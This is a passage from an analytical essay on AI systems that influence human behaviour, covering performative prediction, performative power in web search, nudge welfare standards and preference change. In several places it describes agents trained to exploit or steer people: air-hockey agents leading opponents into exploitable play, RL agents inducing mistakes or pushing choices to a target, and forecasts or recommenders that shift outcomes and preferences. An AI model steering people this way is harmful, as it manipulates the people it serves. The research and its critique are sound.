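Separating defectors is supposed to work by making defection unprofitable, but under the learned planner, defectors' average payoff never fell below cooperators'. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform made people cooperate anyway. The group did well by most measures, including equality, but a cooperator could reasonably object to a planner that leaves free riders better off. Players could refuse any link, which McKee and colleagues regard as some protection for players' autonomy, but refusing a link changes only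 that connection and gives nobody a say in the planner's goal.

### What protects the minority

Voting gives players more of a say, but a majority can vote for a rule that wrongs a minority. Suppose the three players with 10, 4 and 4 coins consider a rule that gives the whole fund to the two poorer ones. If contributions stay at 5, 4 and 4, those two vote for the rule because they each get 10.4 coins instead of 8.32, and the head player is left with 5.

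In this game the head player can respond by contributing nothing, which cuts the others to 6.4 coins. The rule that paid mostly the poorer players failed for this reason. The power to withhold money that the others wanted therefore protected the head player. A minority that has nothing the majority needs, such as patients with a rare and expensive disease, would not have this protection.

Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They argue that this is less of a problem for their question, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in realistic income distributions. They also suggest changing the reward to protect minorities, much as laws do. They present the method as a way to find policies for people to consider, and would leave the decision to human representatives.

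The first reply shows that the likely losers are better-off people, but not that any loss a majority imposes on them is fair. Adding protections is more promising, but someone must then decide whom to protect and how strongly. A simple majority vote can't settle that, since the protections exist to limit what a majority can do.

Designers make other choices before anyone votes, including who takes part and which rules compete. Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. In the investment game, the head player could punish a bad rule by keeping the coins but could not argue against it before the others voted.

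## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

The agents described so far were meant to change people's behavior. A program that only makes predictions can change it too, because people act on predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a driving route that becomes congested because so many drivers heard it was the fastest. A prediction can also help make itself true. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

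The bank example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Economists had worried about such predictions long before. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, and so could not be accurate (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*).

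In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If a poll that influences voters puts a party at 0%, the party will get at least that share of the vote, and if the poll puts it at 100%, the party will get at most that share. As long as the result never jumps as the published figure rises, there must be at least one figure that matches the result after voters have reacted to it.

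### Stable and optimal forecasts

In machine learning, a *loss* measures how wrong a prediction was, and training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. The usual theory assumes that the data stay the same whichever model people use. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, then the model's *performative risk* is

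PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

For example, suppose a school tells students that their chance of passing an exam is θ, and a hopeful forecast makes them work harder. Their real chance is

p = 0.3 + 0.5θ.

Let y be 1 if a student passes and 0 if not, and let the loss be the squared error, (y − θ)². The performative risk is then

p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = 0.30 − 0.1θ.

| Forecast θ | Chance of passing | Expected loss |
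|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that it has itself brought about:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

The stable forecast here is 0.6. When students hear 0.6, 60% of them pass, and 0.6 is the best forecast for a group with a 60% pass rate.

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on the data that it would bring about:

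Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

The optimal forecast is 1, although it tells students something false. They hear that they are certain to pass, and a fifth of them fail. To see why it still has the lower loss, write the expected loss as

p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the result is, and (p − θ)² measures how far the forecast is from the real chance. The forecast of 0.6 matches the real chance but leaves the result hard to predict, so its loss is 0.24 + 0 = 0.24. The forecast of 1 is off by 0.2 but makes the result easier to predict, so its loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

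### Where retraining leads

Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Suppose the school begins by forecasting 0. Then 30% of students pass, so the school forecasts 0.3 for the next group. In that group 45% pass, so the next forecast is 0.45, and the one after is 0.525. The forecasts approach 0.6, with the gap halving each time, so the school never gets near a forecast of 1.

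Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and people react weakly enough to the model. Let ε be how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and the proof requires this factor to be below 1. In the exam example, the factor is 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5.

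Retraining can also make forecasts alternate without ever settling. Suppose every driver takes a road if the forecast chance of a jam is below one half, and avoids it otherwise. After a forecast of 0 the road is jammed, so the retrained model forecasts 1. Drivers then stay away, so the next forecast is 0 again. No forecast is stable here, and the model does best by forecasting one half every time.

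The researchers saw both patterns in a simulation of credit scoring, in which loan applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these changes were hard to make, but never settled when they were very easy. The applicants' records were real, but the researchers had to assume how people would react.

When people react weakly to predictions, a stable model is also close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how strongly the loss depends on the data. In the exam example, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. If students barely reacted to forecasts, with ε = 0.05, the bound would be 0.05. The school could then retrain as usual and lose almost no accuracy.

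### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The part before the bracket is the new model's loss on present data. Reducing it is *learning*, which is what machine learning ordinarily does. The part inside the bracket is the change in loss caused by the change in people's behaviour, and making it negative is *steering*.

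Suppose the school now forecasts 0.6 and considers forecasting 1. If the pass rate stayed at 60%, this change would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40. But forecasting 1 would raise the pass rate to 80%, which lowers the loss by 0.20, from 0.40 to 0.20. That is less than the current 0.24, so the school can reduce its loss by choosing a forecast that changes the pass rate, even though that forecast describes the present students less accurately.

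Steering also helps the students in this case, but the loss doesn't measure that. Suppose θ is instead the forecast chance that a person leaving prison will commit another crime, and employers see the forecast and turn away people with high scores. If the chance of another crime is again 0.3 + 0.5θ, every number stays the same. The most accurate policy is to forecast that everyone will commit another crime, which raises the rate from the stable 60% to 80%. An analyst who looked only at the loss could not tell whether the model had produced more graduates or more crimes.

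Even with exams, the direction in which a forecast steers people can depend on small differences between them. If a group's chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.5θ instead of 0.3 + 0.5θ, its expected loss is 0.20 + 0.1θ. The forecast with the lowest loss is then 0, and only 20% of the group pass. The two groups respond equally well to encouragement, and their chances of passing differ by 10 percentage points when they get the same forecast. If the school picks the forecast with the lowest loss for each group, their pass rates end up 60 points apart.

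The effect is usually smaller than these numbers imply, since few people's prospects depend so heavily on a forecast. But a weaker incentive exists wherever people become easier to predict as they approach one extreme. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, suggest that a video platform could reward creators for consistency because consistent creators have more predictable audiences. A recommender system may likewise gain by shifting its users' preferences.

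### Forecasting an outcome and aiming for one

One response is to stop treating accuracy as the goal. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses the early-warning systems that American school districts use to find students at risk of not graduating. If a system correctly identifies such a student and the school's help succeeds, the student graduates and the prediction looks wrong. A district that judged the system by its accuracy would count this success as an error.

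Kim and Perdomo contrast two losses for forecasting whether a student will graduate. Let θ be the forecast probability of graduating, and let y be 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise. Squared error, (y − θ)², rewards accurate forecasts, while the loss 1 − y rewards only graduation. The two losses can lead to very different graduation rates. Suppose a low forecast brings a student extra tutoring, so that the chance of graduating is 0.9 − 0.5θ. Expected squared error is lowest at θ = 0.575, which gives the student about a 61% chance of graduating. The expected value of 1 − y is lowest at θ = 0, which gives a 90% chance.

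| Forecast chance of graduating | Real chance | Expected squared error | Expected value of 1 − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The stable forecast is 0.6, and the forecast with the lowest squared error is only slightly lower, at 0.575. The forecast that helps the most students graduate is 0, which is the least accurate in the table. But a school with tutors for only some students needs to know who would benefit most, and it can't learn that by forecasting 0 for everyone.

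Kim and Perdomo therefore propose to model how each possible forecast or decision would change the outcome, and to choose a goal afterwards. They assume what they call *outcome performativity*: a prediction may affect what happens to a person, but not the facts that went into the prediction, such as past test scores. Each person x and decision d then has a fixed probability of a good outcome, p(x, d). From an estimate of this function, a decision-maker can compute the best decision for any loss:

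best decision for x = the d that minimises E[loss(x, d, y)], with y = 1 with probability p(x, d).

The same estimate works equally well for a school that wants accurate forecasts, one that wants more graduates, and someone who wants fewer. The researchers call a model that works for a collection of losses in this way a *performative omnipredictor*. They prove that one always exists whose complexity depends on the losses and decision rules under consideration, not on how complicated the world is.

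Learning such a model requires data from decisions made at random. A school would have to choose at random which students to tutor, so some who seem to need tutoring would go without it. HeartSteps randomised its walking suggestions for a similar reason, but missing one matters far less than missing a year of help. The assumption also excludes people who change their own records to get a better prediction, as the loan applicants did in the credit simulation.

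The approach makes the choice of loss explicit, though it doesn't determine which loss to choose. With squared error alone, a school could push students towards failure without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. A school that selects 1 − y as its loss has at least stated what it wants, and parents or teachers can object.

### Accurate forecasts in a bad equilibrium

A forecaster might reply that honest probabilities are enough. A school's forecasts are honest in this sense if they are *calibrated*, meaning that 60% of the students who are told they have a 60% chance of passing actually pass. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a program can always find calibrated predictions, even when people react strongly or a tiny change in a forecast causes a large jump in the outcome. Schools often create these jumps by giving extra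 help to every student below some cut-off. The convergence results from 2020 do not cover such jumps.

The same paper shows how little calibration can guarantee. Suppose an event has a probability of θ + 0.01 if the forecast θ is at most 0.5, and θ − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. But a program that picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and its forecasts pass nearly any statistical check. The event happens about half the time, so the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting 0 would make the event almost never happen, and forecasting 1 would make it almost always happen, so either forecast would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

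"Worst" here refers to prediction error, not welfare. A 50% dropout rate is much worse for students than 1% but much better than 99%, while squared error is equally low at 1% and 99%. A school therefore can't use calibration to judge whether it has settled for a poor result, or use error minimisation to decide whether to raise or lower the dropout rate.

The records of a stable model don't reveal this problem either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. A bank that charges risky-looking customers high rates will find that many of them default, as expected. To learn how many would have repaid at a lower rate, the bank has to lend to some of them at that rate.

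*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that research on performative prediction treats the influence of predictions as a technical problem and looks for an equilibrium. It calls for institutions to keep engaging with what their models do. The objection is fair when the goal is stability, because retraining would stop at a 60% pass rate even if nobody had asked whether 60% was acceptable. It applies less well to Kim and Perdomo's method, which is meant to let people compare objectives. Institutions that want to engage with their models also still need a way to find out how those models affect people.

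### How much can a firm steer people?

Hardt and colleagues propose measuring this directly. Each person u has some data z(u), such as the hours they spend watching a certain kind of video. If the firm took action f, for instance by changing its recommendations, the data would become z_f(u). The firm's *performative power* is

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over people of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

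A firm's performative power is the most it could change people's data, on average, by choosing a different action. An investigator has to specify which people, actions and data to consider, but needn't know what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it is succeeding. Testing any one action gives a lower bound, since the largest effect must be at least as big as that action's effect.

Performative power measures how large a change a predictor could cause, but not whether the change would be beneficial. Suppose the school in the exam example now forecasts 0.6 and may choose any other forecast. Forecasting 1 would raise the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and forecasting 0 would lower it by 30. If the data are the students' chances of passing, the school's power is 0.3 because the largest change it could cause is the harmful one, and it has this power even if it never uses it. A good tutor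 and a skilled propagandist may both have a lot of performative power over their audiences.

Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people, so a firm with little of it can hardly do better than ordinary learning from present data. In their theoretical model, people adapt to a firm's predictions only as long as the service is worth the trouble. A monopoly can therefore make people change a great deal, especially if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. If two firms offer exactly the same service, their power can fall to zero, because people can switch from either to the other.

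*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in web search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, partly by moving rival services down the results page. The study tested how many clicks such a change could redirect. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches on Google and Bing.

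When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks on average. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half. On searches that normally show advertisements or shopping boxes, it lost 66% when the move was combined with those boxes. The estimates for Bing were even larger but less certain, because participants seldom used it.

These percentages are relative to the clicks the result got before, whereas performative power measures the absolute change. If people clicked the top result in half of all searches, a 42% loss would bring that share down to 29%, a change of 21 percentage points. Because the researchers tried only a few cautious rearrangements, Google's real power over clicks may be greater.

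Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the order of results changes what people click. Every link remained on the page, so the rearrangement was a nudge by the usual definition, and a powerful one. The sample was a small group of people willing to install the extension, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. Clicks also don't show whether people found what they needed. A search engine could use the same power to demote a fraudulent shop or an honest competitor.

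### The difference from reinforcement learning

Perdomo and colleagues note that one can treat any performative prediction problem as reinforcement learning, with the model as the action and a low loss as the reward. One can also treat reinforcement learning as performative prediction, because an agent's policy determines which situations and actions end up in its data. On this view, retraining resembles offline reinforcement learning, because each round of training uses records made under the previous policy.

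The forecast a school ends up with depends on the training method. A school that retrains on last year's results treats them as given and moves towards the stable forecast of 0.6. A reinforcement-learning agent, with minus the squared error as its reward, would try different forecasts on different students and find that a forecast of 1 scores best, even with a horizon of only one step. It would then raise the pass rate without having been told to.

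Performative prediction also assumes that the learner gets more information from each trial than a reinforcement-learning agent, which typically sees only the reward for the action it took. Once the school has forecast 0.6 and seen the results, it can calculate the loss that any other forecast would have had on those results. It remains uncertain only about how students would have reacted to a different forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe algorithms that use the extra information to search for an optimal model with fewer trials.

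In the basic version of performative prediction, however, the same model always produces the same distribution of data, no matter what people experienced before. That version therefore can't represent drivers who gradually learn to get past a self-driving car, or users who tire of messages about walking. Reinforcement learning can include such changes as part of the situation, and several of the agents described earlier do this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list later extensions of performative prediction that add history, including one by Góis and colleagues in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions.

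That extension applies to the exam forecast. A fifth of the students who are told they are certain to pass will fail, and the next year's students may hear about it. Suppose those students trust the school's forecasts less, so that the chance of passing falls to 0.3 + 0.2θ. A forecast of 1 then produces a pass rate of 50%, and its expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The best forecast would be about 0.33, if students still believed the school enough to react to it.

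## How clear is the goal in the settings where this works?

A school that trains its forecasts to be accurate may end up raising its pass rate or lowering it. Prediction error is a precise score, but students don't rank outcomes by how predictable they are. So a precise score is not enough to make a goal clear. Four conditions help to check whether a setting has a clear goal:

- Someone fixes the score before the influence begins.
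- The influence changes what people do or know, but not the standard by which they judge the result.
- People can observe the outcome soon afterwards.
- Everyone affected ranks the possible outcomes in the same way.

The unchanged standard and the shared ranking follow from the definition of a clear goal, while fixing the score in advance and seeing the outcome early matter for practical reasons. A designer who picks the score afterwards can make almost any influence look like an improvement. If the outcome takes thirty years to appear, people may agree about what they want but be unable to tell whether the agent is bringing it about.

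| Setting | Score fixed beforehand? | Standard unchanged? | Outcome visible soon? | Ranking shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking game | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a game | Yes, if both players know the scoring |
| Air hockey | Yes | Yes, the shooter follows a fixed rule | Yes, after each shot | No, the players are opponents |
| Basket task | Yes, a table gives the prize values | Yes | Yes, once the player chooses | Yes, only the player is affected |
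| Step prompts | For steps, but not for health | Mostly, though some users may come to enjoy walking | Steps within hours, health after years | Mostly, though some users mind the messages |
| Group games | Yes | Probably | Yes, every round | On more coins for everyone, but not on how to divide them |
| Performative prediction | For prediction error | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Seldom, beyond a general wish for accuracy |

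The basket task fully meets all four conditions, which makes it unusually easy to tell whether a nudge helped. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), a study of language models in tasks where information costs points, can evaluate whether a change in behaviour was beneficial or harmful "in payoff terms". A recommendation is bad if it leads a player to a basket worth less than the one they would otherwise have picked.

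In the cooking game, the shared ranking depends on what the players know. A partner who thinks all soups count the same has no reason to prefer tomatoes, and will see an agent that blocks the way to the onions as just a nuisance. The partner would presumably share the agent's ranking after hearing about the bonus, and that is a reasonable standard for influence that lasts a few seconds in a game. It would be a weaker justification for influence that lasts months, when there is time to explain the scoring and ask whether the partner agrees.

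In the group games, keeping a shared pool from collapsing is a clear goal, because every player can end up with more coins. But the head player and the others still have reason to disagree about how to divide a fund, so the goal there is contested.

Air hockey meets every condition except the shared ranking. The robot's score is precise, nobody's standards change, and the result of each shot is immediately visible. That is enough to train the robot, so an engineer could easily mistake it for a clear goal.

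### Four works cited as beneficial influence

Carroll and colleagues wrote that others had trained AI systems to influence people beneficially in unambiguous settings, citing the cooking-game study, the air-hockey study, Kim and colleagues' work on long-run influence, and the paper that introduced performative power. Only the cooking-game study fits the whole description. In it, Hong and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for a score that both players could want, and tested it with real people.

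Xie and colleagues' air-hockey agent never estimates what the other party wants, and they mention this as a difference from earlier work on influencing people. They describe the agent as leading others towards strategies that it "can exploit for higher rewards", which in air hockey is bad for the shooter.

Their driving example has a better purpose. A self-driving car gradually wins the trust of a speeding driver, who begins to follow it instead of overtaking, and the car then slows the driver down near roadworks. Many drivers would accept this if they understood the danger. But the car would learn to win trust in the same way if it were rewarded for delaying a competitor's delivery vans.

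Kim and colleagues write that an effective agent influences others towards behaviour that is desirable "for its own benefit". One of their tests is matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each player's gain is the other's loss. Their agent did better than LILI, which in turn did better than a method that ignores how the other player learns.

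Another of their tests does have a clear goal. Two players receive identical payoffs, and the game has two stable outcomes, one better for both players. Two copies of the agent consistently reached the better outcome when they played each other, while pairs using the older methods sometimes settled on the worse one. This is beneficial influence by any reasonable standard, but both players were programs.

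Kim and colleagues also point out that other players may learn in biased ways. An agent can then end up with more than it would get in any equilibrium, a situation where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. People often learn in biased ways, so this may be the normal case when the partner is human.

Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power partly to help regulators judge whether a firm is too powerful, and they did not train an agent. One strategy they describe is for a platform to recommend addictive content so that people watch more. Nothing in this example suggests that the influence is beneficial.

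Their measure does leave room for a standard, because an investigator has to choose how to measure the distance between people's data before and after the firm acts. For a video platform, the distance could reflect how hard it is for creators to change their videos, or how much the changes harm viewers. A change that is easy for creators and bad for viewers would count as small under the first choice and large under the second.

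Carroll and colleagues' description of these works as unambiguous is easier to defend. They note that an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem has only one reward function, so there is no conflict over which policy is best and the problem is automatically unambiguous. Air hockey is unambiguous in this sense because the blocker should score as many points as possible. But this concerns only the blocker's reward, and doesn't mean that the shooter benefits.

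The citation is one sentence in a survey of related work, and the citing paper's argument doesn't depend on it. But a reader who accepted it as written would overestimate the evidence that such agents help people. Of the four works, only the cooking-game study tested such help on people, and it had ten participants.

### The reward sets the direction

Training an agent to influence people involves two separate ingredients: how people react, and which reactions earn reward. If R(h) is the reward for reaction h, an agent that looks one step ahead picks

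the action a that maximises Σₕ p(h | s, a) · R(h).

Suppose that a canteen's customers choose between fruit and cake, and 70% take whichever comes first. An agent that earns a point for each portion of fruit taken has an expected score of 0.7 points per customer if it puts the fruit first and 0.3 if it puts the cake first, so it puts the fruit first. If cake earns the point instead, the agent uses the same information about the customers to put the cake first.

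Carroll and colleagues make a similar point when they discuss whether their work could be misused. They argue that targeted influence is already straightforward, because a designer can just reward a system for the desired influence. It is harder, they say, to stop the system from having other influences as side effects.

The cooking study comes close to demonstrating this, since Hong and colleagues could rescore the same recordings and train an agent for a different task. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrate it more clearly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained neural networks to imitate how people behaved in three simple tasks, used reinforcement learning to train agents against these simulated people, and then tested the agents on real people.

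| Task for the person | What the agent controlled | What earned the agent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two boxes, over and over | Which boxes would pay out in each round | The person choosing a particular "target" box |
| Press a key for one symbol but not for another | The order of the symbols | The person making a mistake |
| Invest coins with a partner who may return some | How many coins to return | In one version, its own earnings; in another, equal earnings for both |

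In the box task, the agent had to give both boxes the same number of payouts over the whole game, so it could not simply make the target box more profitable, but it could choose when the payouts came. The software requested the payouts from a separate program before each choice, so the agent could respond to everything the person had done (Dezfouli and colleagues, supplement). It tended to place the target's payouts where the person was likely to find them, and to use up the other box's payouts when the person was likely to choose the target anyway. People chose the target about 70% of the time.

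In the symbol task, people made more mistakes with the agent's order than with a random one. An agent with the opposite reward could presumably have used the same knowledge to find an order that helped people concentrate.

In the investment task, two versions of the agent had opposing aims, with one rewarded for its own earnings and the other for equality. In each round, the person receives 20 coins and decides how many to send to the agent. The coins they send triple in value, and the agent decides how many to give back. If the person sends 10 in the last round, the agent receives 30. The version rewarded for its own earnings should then keep all 30, which leaves the person with 10, but in earlier rounds it has to return enough to keep the person investing. The version rewarded for equality should return 10, so that both have 20. Both versions largely achieved their aims with real people.

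These are small laboratory tasks in which the agent had unusual control over what happened, so they are weak evidence of how easily a program could steer someone's career or vote. But they show that the same training method can lead people towards an arbitrary target, towards mistakes, or towards an equal split. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the method could also help to detect and avoid flawed choices. When CSIRO, the Australian research agency where two of the three researchers worked, published the findings, it warned that organisations should understand both the risks and benefits of such technology.

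As a different safeguard, Hong and colleagues propose making the agent properly uncertain about what people value. An agent that isn't sure whether its partner cares about tomato soup might still put out a plate, since the partner can ignore it, but it would have less reason to block the way to the onions. This could prevent some mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a designer who knows what people want from rewarding the agent for something else.

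### Better off by their own judgement

The designer of an agent at least has to write down a reward, but people who design nudges often leave the goal unstated, perhaps because hardly anyone objects to saving for old age or eating more fruit. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to answer an old worry about paternalism. According to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, most economists had long agreed with John Stuart Mill that a person's own good does not justify forcing them to do something. A nudge doesn't force anyone, and under this standard its designer doesn't impose a goal either.

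Sunstein defended the standard in a 2018 article on how to evaluate nudges. It works best when people already know what they want. A driver who enters a destination into a navigation system can judge its directions by whether they lead there quickly. The standard also works fairly well for someone who wants to stop smoking and keeps giving in, if they regard the cigarettes as a failure of self-control. In other cases, as Sunstein accepts, people would be content with several different outcomes, or the nudge itself would shape what they want. The standard then doesn't identify a single best nudge.

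So the standard is most useful where the goal is already clear. The navigation system meets the same conditions as the basket task. The driver sets the destination in advance, the directions don't change it, and the driver soon finds out whether the directions were good.

Could an economist avoid relying on people's judgements, and use only what they choose? B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to do this in 2009. Let X be a set of options, d the way someone presents them, and C(X, d) the options that a person would choose in that situation. Option x is better than option y for this person if

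y is not in C(X, d), for every relevant situation (X, d) that offers both x and y.

Option x is better for a person than option y if they never choose y when x is available, however the options are presented. This requires no theory of what goes on in the person's mind. For example, someone who always takes the cheaper of two identical phone contracts is better off with the cheaper one.

Automatic enrolment in pensions is a harder case. In the American study described earlier, it raised participation from 49% to 86%. Suppose nobody would join when it took effort but leave after being enrolled automatically. Then 49% would participate either way, 14% would stay out either way, and 37% would follow the default. That 37% are the only people whose choice the nudge changes, and for them neither option is better by this criterion, because each of them chooses saving in one situation and not saving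 in the other.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that an economist may leave out situations in which there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or failed to notice something important. If people didn't join because they never saw the form, that choice shouldn't count, and saving comes out ahead. But some people may stay in a plan because they never noticed that they had been enrolled, and leaving out that situation too would remove the evidence in favour of saving. So whether the criterion gives a clear answer depends on which choices the economist judges to be mistakes.

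In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational being trapped inside an error-prone mind. On this view, removing the errors of attention, memory and self-control would leave the being's true preferences. They object that psychology gives no reason to expect such preferences to exist.

A customer in the canteen might take fruit when the fruit comes first and cake when the cake comes first. If they overlooked the fruit, paying better attention would fix the problem. But if they see everything, know the nutritional facts, and simply feel more like eating whatever they saw first, there is no mistake to correct. Each display brings out a real desire, and neither desire is more truly the customer's preference than the other.

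One can reply, along the lines of Sunstein's navigation example, that many mistakes are about means rather than ends. An employee who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical pension funds has presumably misread the fees, and we can say so without a theory of their inner self. The canteen also has to put something first, so it can't avoid influencing customers. That answers the complaint that it shouldn't influence anyone, but it doesn't show that the fruit should come first. To justify that, the manager needs a reason such as health, and should state that reason instead of appealing to customers' hidden preferences.

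### What a planner would have to know

Even if people have stable preferences, a nudge that moves average behaviour in the right direction can make them worse off. Hunt Allcott and colleagues show this in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (2025). They argue that a nudge's effect on welfare also depends on whether it reduces the differences between people's errors.

Take two people who buy sugary drinks. One overvalues a drink by 2 units because they underestimate the harm, and the other values it correctly. In a simple model, the loss from such an error grows with its square. Someone whose error is twice as large buys about twice as many drinks that they would be better off without, and each of those costs them about twice as much on average. Before any label appears, the two losses are proportional to

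2² + 0² = 4.

Suppose the first person ignores a warning label, while the second is so alarmed that they now undervalue the drink by 2 units. The average error falls from 1 to 0 and sales go down, but the losses are now proportional to 2² + (−2)² = 8. If a different label had affected only the first person, and by the same amount, the average error would also have fallen to 0, but the losses would have disappeared. Someone who looked only at average sales couldn't tell the two labels apart.

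Allcott and colleagues applied their method to randomised experiments with fuel-economy labels for cars and health labels for sugary drinks. Both kinds of label moved average behaviour in the intended direction, but in the researchers' model they may have lowered welfare, because they made people's errors more unequal. A label that mainly reaches the people who misjudge the harm would still do well by the same calculation, so a designer needs to know who responds and how wrong each of them was.

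The economists Charles Manski and Eytan Sheshinski doubt that anyone has this knowledge. They mainly study policies that restrict choice, but the difficulty also applies to nudges. If everyone had the same preferences and the planner knew them, the planner could just require the best option. When preferences differ, the loss from leaving people to choose depends on a product:

loss = Σ (share of people of each type) × (chance that they choose wrongly) × (cost of the mistake).

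Suppose 80 of 100 employees would each gain £100 from joining a savings plan, while the other 20 have expensive debts and would each lose £300. Requiring everyone to join costs the indebted employees £6,000. Now suppose employees choose for themselves, and half of the 80 mistakenly stay out while two of the 20 mistakenly join. These mistakes cost £4,000 + £600 = £4,600, so free choice is better. If 70% of the 80 stayed out instead, the mistakes would cost £6,200, and the requirement would be slightly better.

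To decide, a planner has to know how often people make mistakes, but can't infer this from the number who join. In the first case, 42 of the 100 employees join, but the same number would join if only 42 had anything to gain and nobody made a mistake. Requiring everyone to join would then harm the other 58. Economists can add assumptions about how people choose, but Manski and Sheshinski stress that several models may fit the same choices.

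A result from Manski's earlier work shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose that a medical treatment either works or doesn't, and that treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Let C be the sum of the two rates, here 1.1. If the planner knows nothing about how well people choose, the success rate when they choose for themselves can be anywhere between

max(0, C − 1) and min(C, 1),

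which is between 10% and 100%. At least 10% of patients must respond to both treatments, so they will succeed whichever they choose. It is also possible that everyone responds to at least one treatment, in which case perfect choices would cure everybody. Trials of the two treatments alone can't narrow this range. With success rates of 90% each, it would be only 80% to 100%, so the lack of knowledge matters less when both options are good.

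Supporters of mild paternalism have a reply that doesn't require precise knowledge. In 2003, Colin Camerer and colleagues recommended policies that greatly benefit people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to people who don't. Enrolling employees in a pension plan by default might be such a policy if they can leave with one phone call. The indebted employees lose a few minutes, and the others may gain years of savings, so the planner needn't know exactly how many there are of each. The argument works only if the people who would be better off outside the plan make the call. If the 20 with debts are also the least likely to open their post, the default harms them almost as much as a requirement would. The label was also easy to ignore, but it still alarmed a well-informed buyer.

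Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should assume the planner also has limited knowledge, and compare policies under uncertainty instead of claiming to find the best one. For a program that computes nudges, this could mean checking whether a nudge would still help if people's errors differed somewhat from the program's estimate. That is a realistic improvement, but it assumes that each person has a settled preference.

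### Choices that change the chooser

In 2019 Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul examined what happens to his standard when a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their preferences. Paul had argued in the earlier book *Transformative Experience* that people facing some choices, such as whether to have a child, cannot fully know beforehand what the new life will be like and may care about different things once they are living it.

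Suppose a company automatically puts new graduates on a two-year posting abroad, which they can turn down with one email. Those who go come to love living in new places, while those who stay become attached to home. If the company asks them afterwards whether they are better off by their own judgement, both groups say yes, as they would if the default were to stay at home. If it asks beforehand, it gets the opinion of people who don't yet know what they would come to value.

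Very few nudges change a person's character. A star next to the best basket doesn't, and neither does a reminder to brush one's teeth. For most nudges, the person would give the same answer before and after, so the standard works as intended. But a small nudge can have a large effect, as when the email takes a minute to write and the posting may determine whom someone marries.

Carroll and colleagues say it is still debated what welfare means for a person whose preferences change, and they list Paul and Sunstein's article among works on the question. The question can arise without any single dramatic experience when an agent meets the same person every day for years. Each recommendation can be trivial and seem fine by the person's tastes that day, while those tastes slowly move far from where they began.

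## What if the influence changes the standard by which it is judged?

Someone whose tastes have drifted for years may like where they ended up, even if they would have hated the idea at the start. If an agent caused the drift, whether it helped them depends on whether we judge by their earlier opinion or their later one.

Carroll and colleagues built a model to study this choice. It has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person could be in, and the agent's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. Let s be the situation, θ the person's cognitive state and a the agent's action. The chance of what comes next is

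p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

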